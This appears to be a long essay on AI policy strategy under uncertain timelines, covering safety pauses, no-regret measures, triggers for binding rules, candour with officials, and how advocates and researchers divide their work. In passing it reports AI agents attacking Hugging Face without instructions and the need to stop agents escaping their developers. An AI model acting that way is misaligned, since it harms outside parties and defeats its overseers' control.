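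One way to keep both promises is to stop improving AI first, put all computing power into safety, and then follow the original path. This works because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In the scenario it quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. Gan calculates that such a policy would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research were barely productive enough for the policy to work. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

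Researchers might learn more from a later pause, as Carl Shulman expects, because they would have stronger models to study. But a later pause couldn't undo a period in which the risk had already exceeded the ceiling.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan's inputs are one group's judgements about events that haven't happened. The model still shows why that productivity is worth measuring. If safety research turned out to be as productive as he assumes, a pause of seven and a half months would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the value over five years. An adviser who chooses to wait should therefore ask for research on how productive safety work is, because another year of measuring how fast AI is improving wouldn't answer that question.

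### Clark's two lists

In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he wanted to be more open about his belief that powerful AI would arrive soon, probably during Trump's presidency. He worried about recommending policies that made sense only if he was right.

Until then he had recommended what he called "no regret" actions, which he thought would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He wanted outside organisations that could measure and test AI, better government monitoring of its effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at the leading AI companies.

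He then said this would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. For that case he listed three stronger measures, each of which he might regret if AI took longer.

| Short-timeline bet | Benefit if AI is close | Cost if AI is far off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme security at AI companies | Hackers and disloyal employees are less likely to succeed | Staff are miserable, progress slows, and companies may later drop the precautions |
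| Compulsory testing by outsiders before release | Testing no longer depends on companies volunteering | Development slows, and there may be a backlash like the one against SB 1047 |
| Loud warnings about specific misuses, perhaps with demonstrations | Policymakers pay attention | If the misuse doesn't happen, officials take later warnings less seriously |

The warnings may also give criminals ideas, whether timelines are short or long. Clark did not say which of the three he would choose. He thought that AI companies should admit how hard the trade-offs were and that more people needed to discuss them.

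In the two-period model, a no-regret measure has a break-even probability of zero. But G, its gain if AI arrives early, may be tiny, which is what worries Clark.

Clark's sorting is open to dispute. More chips and electricity may let companies build dangerous systems sooner, so if timelines are short, anyone who wants AI to progress slowly over the next decade could regret the investment. Clark's company also needs both. Security is on both lists, differing only in degree. Ordinary protections are worth having for decades, but few people would work under extreme security for ten years because an attack might be coming.

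#### The bets at the end of 2026

The earlier of Clark's two dates has nearly passed without powerful AI, but his bets have not aged equally.

Compulsory testing now looks worthwhile even if timelines are long. Clark's company supports it, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits. Existing models can help attackers break into computer systems, so testing would be useful even if AI never improved again. The friction and opposition that Clark expected are real, but they now come with addressing a danger that already exists.

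Extreme security is harder to judge. Both parties in Congress favor protecting American models from Chinese theft, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that companies also need to stop their own agents from escaping. Good protection against theft and escape seems worth having on any timeline. Measures that make a laboratory unbearable to work in are still a bet on short timelines, since a company might have to keep them in place for ten years.

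Whether someone would regret a loud warning depends on which misuse they warned about. A person who warned in early 2025 that AI would soon become a serious hacking tool now looks perceptive, but someone who said terrorists were about to use it to make a pathogen may have done the damage to credibility that Anton Leicht described. Such an attack could still happen, and fewer officials may be paying attention to warnings by then.

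So a measure can move from one of Clark's lists to the other even if nobody's timeline changes, because once a danger exists, the case for dealing with it no longer depends on a forecast.

### Building the capacity to act

Some writers propose a middle course, in which governments prepare to regulate AI without deciding yet how strictly to do it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, start from five assumptions:

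- transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years;
- its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible rules;
- nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it;
- it will eventually need some governance, because of its importance to national security;
- institutions take a long time to build.

They reject leaving AI to the market, because companies under competitive pressure spend too little on preventing harm to everyone else. They also reject imposing strict rules now, which could drive development abroad and delay AI's benefits. Officials also can't use the precautionary principle to decide what to regulate when nobody knows what the risks are.

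Winter and Bullock instead want governments to collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, share what they learn with allies, and publish voluntary security standards for the whole supply chain. They also want legal definitions to be quick to update and governments to be able to test models before release. They expect the cost to fall on taxpayers, with companies bearing almost none of it.

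Their list includes both voluntary and mandatory testing. In 2025 Clark had called mandatory testing extremely costly, so whether the burden would be negligible, as promised, depends on what the tests involve and whether a failed test can stop a release. They also argue that if governments take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. That argument would equally justify slowing development for a decade, so it gives no reason to prefer a new testing laboratory. Their stronger argument is that capacity takes years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be able to respond only crudely or not at all.

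Sarma and colleagues at RAND compare AI forecasts with military planning. American planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, how much it would matter, and whether they would be ready. For AI, Sarma and colleagues want plans that officials can change as their goals change, and that can cope with surprises and survive shocks. They also want officials to base different policies on different evidence. Safety rules should depend on what AI can do and whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders. Help for workers can follow job losses, while investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines.

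#### Twenty options and five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has tried to test policies against several futures. Its *AI Preparedness* uses five scenarios: AI progress runs into diminishing returns (Plateau), a few companies come to dominate (Big AI), the United States and China put competition ahead of safety (Arms Race), an incident brings governments together (Diplomacy), or AI systems automate their own improvement (Takeoff).

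The think tank's evaluators began with more than forty policies and judged how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each one was, and how well it would work in each scenario. They also said how confident they were in recommending each policy and picked their ten favourites. This left twenty policies, six of which counted as very urgent: unified European capital markets, government AI experts paid close to industry rates, zones where companies can build data centres quickly, AI-powered cyber defence, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic research on AI safety.

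The first of the six, unified capital markets, shows how the test worked. Unified markets would help Europe pay for its own AI if a few companies dominated or the great powers were racing, and would let it raise money quickly in a takeoff. If progress slowed, they would matter less but still help businesses put AI to use.

The evaluators gave the same measure the lowest score for political feasibility and the highest for difficulty. Twenty-seven countries would have to harmonise their insolvency and financial rules, and European politicians have been trying to integrate their capital markets for years. A policy can be useful in every scenario and still have little chance of being ready for the one that would arrive soonest. CFG admits this problem in the takeoff scenario, where Europe could not build capacity fast enough and would need to have it already.

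### Whether preparation is enough

The test also excludes measures that would help greatly in one scenario but do slight harm in the others. Suppose one policy is worth 3 units in all five scenarios, and another is worth 40 units in Takeoff but costs 2 in each of the others. Only the first does well in every scenario, but the second is better on average if the chance of Takeoff is above about 12%. CFG acknowledges that it favours robust and achievable policies over those that are politically difficult or suit only one scenario. An emergency plan to slow AI development would probably have both drawbacks.

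Its twenty options do include equipment for checking compliance with an international agreement, such as ways to track chips. Any treaty to slow AI development would need such equipment. But it is among the options for long-term positioning, not the six very urgent ones, even though a government that expected AI in 2028 would need to start on it first.

Supporters of preparation can reply that strong measures depend on it. A government can't enforce a limit on dangerous models if its staff can't recognise a dangerous model, and a committee with no experience of incident reports will struggle to interpret one. In the earlier example, preparation cut the time needed for a law from twelve months to six and made waiting better than asking now. Those who want the slow decade should therefore support most of these measures too.

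That reply is persuasive for AI in 2031 but much less so for AI in 2027. Sarma and colleagues accept that events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend if the forecasts of one to four years are right, and they take this as a reason to hurry. But some of the work can't go much faster. Hiring experts on government terms takes time, and hiring them doesn't give them the power to stop anything. If Clark was right that his first list was almost certainly too weak for 2027, most of the packages here probably are too, because they contain largely the same measures.

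Measures that hold up on any timeline make more sense as part of a plan that also includes a strong measure, drafted in advance, and an agreement about what would bring it into force.

### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that sets off a stronger measure. It makes waiting more credible, because an adviser who has said what would change her mind can't quietly raise the standard of proof each year. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make officials abandon plans based on long timelines: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

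Congress has used triggers before. Under a law passed in 1970, unemployed Americans can claim extra weeks of benefits when the unemployment rate in their state passes a set level, without a new vote at the start of each recession. The trigger works because the government already collects the figures and states can't easily fake them. But it has often provided too little help or provided it too late, and Congress has passed emergency extensions in most recessions since.

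AI has no agreed measure comparable to the unemployment rate. AI companies know best how much of their research AI is doing, but Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may help its competitors or attract regulators if it is the only one to report this. They want the companies to agree on a standard way of measuring it. They also think that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. If a legal trigger imposed strict rules once AI did half of a company's research, the company would have a strong reason to find that AI did slightly less.

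#### Amodei's change of mind

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided it was time for stronger rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he draws on Anthropic's own safety policy to explain why he had started with transparency laws. He writes that when the company fixed requirements for future models, those that mattered very little could end up taking 95% of the effort. He feared that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would have the same problem, and expected the information from transparency laws to help legislators write better laws later.

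By June he thought the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had exposed serious dangers to banks, infrastructure and national security. He proposed treating the most powerful models like aircraft, which need official approval before they can fly. Independent testers would check whether each model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or be used to automate AI research. The government could block or reverse a release, and companies would have to meet security standards and report incidents promptly.

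He said governments might need more aggressive measures if AI came to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than it resembled aircraft, but he did not propose any, saying he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". Three months later he was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

The evidence changed and the policy followed, which looks like a trigger working as it should, but Amodei recognised the moment only when it came. If he had named in 2025 the capability that would justify binding rules, legislators could have started drafting them then. By his own estimate, even the governments that were becoming more willing to act were at least a year behind the technology. He also named no measurement that would show when AI had become more like nuclear material, so an official who agrees with him completely still can't tell when to take the next step.

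### Whether crunch time has begun

Several possible triggers already have some evidence behind them, and they do not all point the same way.

| Indicator | What it would show | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does much of the research on AI | Crunch time, as Ajeya Cotra defines it | METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, while OpenAI reports a small increase | Companies control the data |
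| AI completes projects lasting several weeks | Long timelines need revising | Ramez Naam finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks | The answer depends on the tasks |
| A company declares that a model has crossed a danger threshold | A model may be able to do serious harm | In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stricter safeguards because they couldn't rule out help with biological weapons | The company sets the threshold and runs most of the tests |
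| AI agents attack outsiders without instructions | Developers can't fully control their systems | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | It reveals little about the speed of research |

The first row matters most because it bears directly on whether crunch time has begun. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. That doesn't mean it does most of the research, because people still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

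A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell whether AI has passed RAND's 50% mark. Suppose that AI does some share of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. If the share is half, research goes twice as fast. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic corresponds to a share of 41%. METR's wider range, once reduced to the part due to AI, allows anything from about a fifth to three-fifths. So the 50% trigger may or may not have gone off at Anthropic, and it has probably not gone off at OpenAI. (The calculation ignores delays caused by a shortage of computing power, so the true shares could be higher.)

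Declared thresholds are less useful than they seem. In both 2025 cases, the company acted because it couldn't show that its model was safe enough, without having proved that the model was dangerous. That is a sensible rule for a company, but it means a declaration can reflect poor tests as well as a powerful model. Companies can also change voluntary policies more easily than legislators can change a law, which Amodei counts as an advantage, so an official who ties a law to a company's threshold should expect the threshold to change.

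The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest of the four. An official who had written in 2025 that she would support binding rules once AI agents attacked an outside organisation on their own initiative would have seen that condition met in July. But the attack is evidence about control, and it can't establish that a twelve-month crunch has begun. It would be just as good a reason for inspections if AI research were not accelerating.

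The evidence is strong enough for rules on testing, security and incidents, but weaker for the claim that crunch time has begun, which rests mainly on one company's redacted data. A half-confirmed trigger should at least lead to an attempt to confirm it. The adviser's committee could ask Anthropic for the material it withheld, in confidence if necessary, and ask the other leading companies for the same figures. That would take weeks and would not commit anyone to a forecast.

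She could also write a trigger into the law. The risk ceiling in Gan's model is one example. It has no effect until the danger reaches the limit, then slows the company just enough to keep the danger from rising further. The AI Futures Project has suggested a ceiling of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would have to estimate that chance, and two honest teams might differ by a factor of ten. Another of the group's proposals would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. Inspectors could check that far more easily, but it would apply whether or not the danger was high.

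### Deadlines that keep moving

Triggers for stronger action don't specify when someone who expected AI soon should stop expecting it. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people who worry about AI pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did when the post appeared. The author expects them to decide instead that timelines were a little longer than they thought and that AGI is still just around the corner.

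The proposal is modelled on a stop-loss order, in which an investor decides in advance to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level. Without a commitment like this, the author fears, no result will ever count against the forecast, because if the events in *AI 2027* don't happen, its supporters could say that the warning prevented them. The author also worries about the effect of permanent alarm, arguing that fear is useful in a burning house but exhausts people if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades.

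The first reply objected that 2028 was the wrong test. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought AI was most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037, so they expected nothing terrible by 2028 and would learn little from a quiet year. That was a fair answer in 2025, but it is weaker for anyone who has since adopted the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026, because they should learn a good deal from an uneventful 2027.

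Even so, a forecaster can follow the rules of forecasting and still have to move a date. The Kokotajlo forecast that Toby Ord broke down by presidential term had a median of 2030, with 28% of the probability before January 2029 and 35% in the following term. If AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the 28% drops out and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%. The median then moves to early 2033, still about four years away, although the forecaster hasn't changed his mind about anything.

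One missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster, but several together are much stronger. Suppose an adviser is equally inclined to trust a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of AI in the next two years and one who gives 5%. If nothing happens, her trust in the bolder forecaster should fall from 50% to 39%. If both repeat their forecasts every two years and nothing happens five times in a row, it should fall to 9%. She would have good reason to stop listening to the bolder forecaster well before the fifth miss.

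She can avoid much of the argument by writing her own stop-loss order now, based on measurements as well as dates. She might, for example, decide to drop her request for the slow decade if, by January 2029, AI is speeding up research no more than it did in late 2026 and the leading companies have published enough data to check. The commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested another sign to watch for. AI companies have increased their computing power quickly by spending more money. Once they have bought most of the available chips, they will have to wait for manufacturers to make more, and progress might slow markedly. An adviser who sees that happen would have a reason to expect AI later, even if no forecast had yet failed.

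## Saying openly what one believes, and dividing the work

The adviser now has a forecast, a draft bill and a date on which she will reconsider both. She still has to decide how much of this to tell the committee, which is a separate decision from what to ask for. She could tell the committee that she sees a 40% chance of transformative AI before 2029 and still ask only for disclosure rules. She could also ask for the slow decade and talk only about jobs, without mentioning her forecast. People often confuse the two decisions, and the two-period model combines them, because its loud option is a strong request with a short timeline as the reason.

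| | Asks for disclosure rules | Asks for the slow decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States her forecast | If AI comes late, members remember a forecast that failed but cost them little | If AI comes late, members remember both the forecast and the size of the request |
| Keeps it to herself | Nobody can accuse her of a false alarm, but if AI comes early, members will ask why she didn't warn them | Members judge the request on reasons that aren't hers, and may find out |

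In the model's first example, a false alarm loses her 3 units of influence, and raising the issue early gains her 1. Suppose the forecast accounts for 1 of the 3 units lost and the request for the other 2, while the gain comes entirely from discussing the issue. If she states her forecast and asks only for disclosure rules, the loss and the gain cancel out when AI comes late. She should then speak however unlikely early arrival is, provided that a warning would do some good if AI did come early. The split is a guess, but the swine flu affair of 1976 suggests that asking for a lot does more damage than voicing a worry that proves unfounded.

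### Reasons for candour

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that a lump is cancer, but just tells the patient to come back in six months because she doesn't want to lose his trust by alarming him. Even if the lump is harmless, she has treated him badly, because he agreed to wait without knowing what she believed. Committee members depend on their adviser in a similar way. If honesty is a duty, the adviser owes them her forecast even when sharing it reduces her influence. The duty is strongest towards people who ask her directly or pay for her advice, and it doesn't require campaigners to include a full forecast in every leaflet.

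Most defenders of candour also claim that it works. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urges people who work on AI policy to say what they believe, loudly and often. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was about to publish a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was more worried that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, starting in perhaps as little as three years.

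Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the main problem, which a person can do politely. Someone who fears superintelligence lacks this courage if she talks only about terrorists using AI to make weapons, or if she calls the danger tiny but too serious to ignore when she thinks it is large.

His evidence is encouraging but limited. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials, whose public support a bill needs, declined to comment, including some who had praised the book in private.

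Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from the defeat of California's SB 1047. Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI might cause extinction, and to design the bill around that threat. His friend, who had helped write the bill, thought after the veto that it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares pointed out that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance still talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. Like Leicht, he thought asking only for reports made the danger harder to believe. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both views.

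In the comments on the post, a critic asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the companies and investors who opposed SB 1047 would surely have opposed that one too. Soares recalled thinking that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight. So even he accepts that candour may make a bill less likely to pass. But his advice would have changed both what the bill said about the danger and what it required of companies. The drafters could instead have named extinction in the preamble and left the companies' duties unchanged, and nobody knows how that bill would have fared.

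People who are unsure what should happen next find it harder to be candid. Another commenter could not honestly tell officials that AI development "should stop", because some ways of stopping it might make things much worse, as the fall of the Shah did for the Iranian leftists who had called for it. Someone replied that people with this worry often tell outsiders that they prefer to continue, and leave out that they would stop if they could do it safely. An adviser in this position can say both that she wishes companies weren't racing to build superintelligence and that she doesn't yet know of a way to stop them that she trusts.

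#### A letter that named no risk

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, gave an example in 2026 of groups holding back their views. About ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must never cross, and in private they took catastrophic risks seriously. Yet the text they agreed on named no risks, not even cyberattacks, because they wanted it to win them access to officials and feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. Segerie hesitated for two weeks and pushed for them to name the risks. CeSIA eventually refused to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA had itself once removed the page about risks from its website, which Segerie now regards as a mistake.

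Segerie also looked through 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. About 7% raised something like a loss of control over AI, but fewer than 1% described it as a threat to humanity's existence. He sees this as self-censorship. That may be partly true, but many organisations that write to the UN about AI probably never held the belief he thinks they are hiding.

His practical argument is that officials can't defend a recommendation if they never learned the reason for it. Suppose the adviser sells her disclosure rules as consumer protection. If a company then shows that hardly any consumers read the disclosures, the committee may drop the rules, because nobody told its members that the rules were meant to help the government notice dangerous systems.

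Segerie's organisation exists to have such conversations with officials, so he has a stake in the argument. He allows exceptions. He thinks an adviser may sometimes leave out the worst risks in a first meeting if her recommendation makes sense without them.

### How the warning sounds to an official

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, imagines the morning of a senior policymaker. She thinks about a land war in Europe and about inflation, expects the United States and China to collide, and learns from a classified briefing that seventeen groups are planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless she makes AI her priority. Clark thinks people who bring such warnings often don't realise how crazy they sound.

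The policymaker gets little reward for listening. If her policies work, she has prevented a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and few others expected. When she asks the young person how she did, the young person tells her that her policies were only the minimum and that the danger has grown since.

Clark had said a month earlier that he wanted to be more open about his own timelines, so he wasn't recommending silence. His portrait is more useful as advice about how to speak. A commenter on Soares's post, who broadly agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, warned against treating a contested claim as obvious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. He finds it easier to persuade people that AI will be enormously important than that it might seize control, and he tries to show that he knows the second claim is harder to accept.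 The adviser can do the same. She can also give her 40% as a number, since experiments on weather warnings suggest that stating a probability helps when the recommended action is unusual.

Soares's dinner companion shows that some officials are already more worried than their advisers dare to be. Others are like Clark's policymaker, and one meeting is unlikely to change their minds. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, a comparatively effective form of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If an official needs to hear a strange idea several times from different people, an adviser who waits until it no longer sounds strange is relying on others to say it first.

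The public may react differently from officials. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and researchers then measured their willingness to act. Extinction moved them least, scoring 14 out of 100. The post also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair because signing a petition takes less effort than going to a march.

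Willingness to act also differs from belief, since someone may think that AI could kill everyone but see nothing useful to do about it. A campaigner who sincerely worries about jobs can talk about jobs first without deceiving anyone, as long as she doesn't hide what worries her most.

### Leicht's warning about a movement

Anton Leicht objects mainly to what advocates ask for and whom they recruit to ask for it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argued that a popular movement needs a simple demand it can repeat for years. He had already warned that AI laws go out of date quickly, and a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have had the same problem. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. He therefore expected people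 with more tangible grievances, such as lost jobs or dislike of technology companies, to take over the movement.

He also feared that organisers would undermine the support they already had. In his account, senators voted down the proposed freeze on state AI laws in July 2025 because the public opposition looked genuine. If wealthy funders had recruited the people who complained, supporters of the freeze could have dismissed every complaint as manufactured. He preferred narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against images of child sexual abuse.

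Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues instead that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. The elections of November 2026 partly support both views. PauseAI and others had been organising for years and public concern still grew into a political force, so their efforts don't seem to have discredited it. But voters used that force mainly to restrict data centres, which is close to the takeover Leicht predicted. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* similarly finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, towns fighting data centres and researchers who write about superintelligence.

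His objection about changing demands is stronger against campaigns for a particular law than against a group that wants all frontier development to stop, because the group's demand doesn't depend on a technical threshold.

### Radicals and moderates

*Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (Leicht, February 2025) proposes dividing AI safety work among separate groups: scientists who explain what experts agree on, researchers who design policies, and advocates who fight for them. The advocates could then accuse politicians of gambling with the world, and those politicians would still meet with the researchers. Leicht thought this was hard at the time because outsiders saw AI safety as a single bloc. When some groups staked everything on SB 1047 and lost, most of the others suffered too.

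Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extremists on its moderates the radical flank effect. In the 1980s, Herbert Haines studied the income of American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that moderate groups received more money from outside donors as radical ones became prominent. But much else in American politics changed over the same period, so we can't tell from his figures whether the radicals caused the increase.

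In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. The researchers varied the radical group's methods and aims but kept the description of the moderate group the same. When the radicals used methods such as destroying property, participants found the moderates less extreme and supported them more. Radical aims did not have this effect. Going by these experiments, a call to ban superintelligence would make disclosure rules look more reasonable only if the group behind it also used radical methods.

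A later study tested the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers couldn't assign people to hear about the protests, so the increased awareness may not have caused the increased support. People who like an organisation also may not vote for its policies.

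Violence seems to help less when the stakes are higher. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government or end an occupation. Armed groups fighting for the same cause brought no overall benefit. Campaigns that had armed groups alongside them also had fewer participants, which seems to have reduced their chance of success.

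None of these studies measured how legislators react to campaigns about AI. Leicht reads the wider research as showing that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as clearly separate, and he doubts that people would see them that way in this case.

#### The attack on Sam Altman's home

An attack in April 2026 showed how easily people connect such groups. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. Reporters began asking about PauseAI and Stop AI, which favours civil disobedience. Both groups condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public server, but PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. When Holly Elmore of PauseAI US arrived in Washington to prepare for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with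 members of Congress, she ended up answering questions about the attack.

Elmore had already expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Despite this clear separation, the two groups faced the same questions. Karpf observes in *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals* that political violence reliably sets off a rush to discredit whatever movement people associate with it.

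Some critics blame the warnings. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher whose newsletter criticises AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) also recommends toning it down. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and said that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. The attack alone doesn't show what caused it, but it is a reason for anyone who talks publicly about extinction to offer listeners something lawful to do. One of Stop AI's leaders defended her group's protests in this way.

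Suppose the adviser gains 1 unit of influence from a street campaign if the committee sees her as separate from it, and loses 2 if the committee doesn't. The campaign then helps her on average only if the chance that the committee sees her as separate is above two-thirds. Members' aides will probably look for connections between her and the campaign. Leicht, in *No More Neutral Experts*, expects policymakers to ask their staff who the safety advocates are, and to become less willing to treat them as neutral. Such connections aren't hard to find, as PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

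Honesty also limits how far groups can divide the work. They can make different requests because they have different skills and audiences. But if the adviser and the campaigner both put the chance of early arrival at 40%, they should both say so when a senator asks. A moderate group deceives the people it advises if it pretends to have longer timelines so that its radical friends look extreme. Leicht also warns against faking diversity and says that groups need to disagree in earnest, sometimes in public.

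### Moving resources from research to advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, thought the field had divided its work badly. In 2025 he estimated that the equivalent of 202.5 people worked full time on research into US AI governance and 55.75 on advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He wanted more advocates than researchers because he thought researchers already understood AI companies' bad incentives, and changing those incentives would take political work.

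He estimated that the policies his group proposed, such as audits of the largest models, would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. If the policies had even a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, they would be worth $1 trillion at $1 million per life. This supports modest, low-cost rules, but the same calculation can't be used to justify a decade of slower AI development, which would cost far more.

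He also didn't think advocates could avoid opposition by waiting. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, so at least one would notice an AI bill whenever it appeared. He argued that people learn politics by practising it, so another year of writing papers wouldn't prepare anyone to win over a senator. He proposed professional recruiters, long-term funding for advocacy groups, and training for researchers who want to switch to advocacy.

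In the discussion of Green-Lowe's proposal, one person objected that advocates had already turned Republicans against a cause that used to be fairly neutral by working through the Biden administration. Green-Lowe partly agreed. He said that advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties, but that the Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. Another commenter pointed out that people who are good at AI research are rarely good at lobbying. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research and wanted to move resources only from governance research.

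He is probably right that the field had too few advocates, though he ran an organisation that needed the money. Segerie, who also runs one, reached a similar conclusion from his own meetings and suggested one advocate per researcher, or even three. Neither shows that the next advocate would achieve as much as the average one. Green-Lowe thought it obvious that more money improves a campaign's chances, but in *The Flood* Leicht describes a 2026 congressional primary in New York where $19 million in support of Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety, drew heavy spending against him. Bores lost to the candidate who had been the favourite from the start.

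Green-Lowe's own schedule also limits what new advocates could do on short timelines. He thought that if funders started in May 2025, building a mass movement and turning its demands into binding rules would take until about 2030. A similar effort begun in early 2027 would finish around 2032, so someone who expects AI in 2028 would do better to support advocates who already know the committee's members.

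### Four people with the same forecast

Suppose a junior official, a campaigner, a company's policy adviser and a funder all give transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029.

The junior official has few contacts of his own, and his manager signs his memos. He can put the forecast in writing once, define what he means by transformative AI, and list the signs he expects to see before it arrives. He should ask for things his department can do. If a minister asks whether he believes the frightening version, he should say yes and give the number. He doesn't need to demand the slow decade as well, because campaigners can do that and he would risk his access to the minister.

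The campaigner's job is to make strong demands. She can ask for the slow decade in public, keep her protests legal, and avoid implying that sympathetic officials secretly agree with her. She should also be careful about whom she attacks. In mid-2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over a draft law that combined stronger federal safety rules with limits on state ones. Leicht thinks the group's strategy was defensible but fears that other politicians will learn not to propose compromises.

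The company's policy adviser has better evidence than the others but more reason to expect not to be believed. In *Politico*, a blog post about an interview with Jack Clark, Willison quotes Clark's promise that he and Anthropic would be more forthright in 2025 about how quickly powerful AI was arriving. Willison says he usually ignores such statements from laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but takes Clark more seriously because of his long-running newsletter. Few policy staff have such a record, so they should bring data that officials can check and say openly what the company stands to gain. They can also press their chief executive to be as frank with heads of state as with employees, since Segerie points out that few people have better access.

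The funder can support people in all of these roles except the official's. Leicht expected employees of AI companies to become rich when the companies went public, and he wanted donors to have a wide choice of groups by then, with different politics and ideas about safety. Otherwise, he feared, a few organisations would receive most of the money and give opponents a single target. The opposing argument is that one well-funded coalition has a better chance of passing a law than a dozen groups that contradict each other. New groups also need time to earn a reputation in Washington, so a funder who expects AI in 2028 can't spread her money as widely as one who expects it in 2036. If the funder pays for both protests and policy research, she should disclose both grants before a hostile aide finds them.
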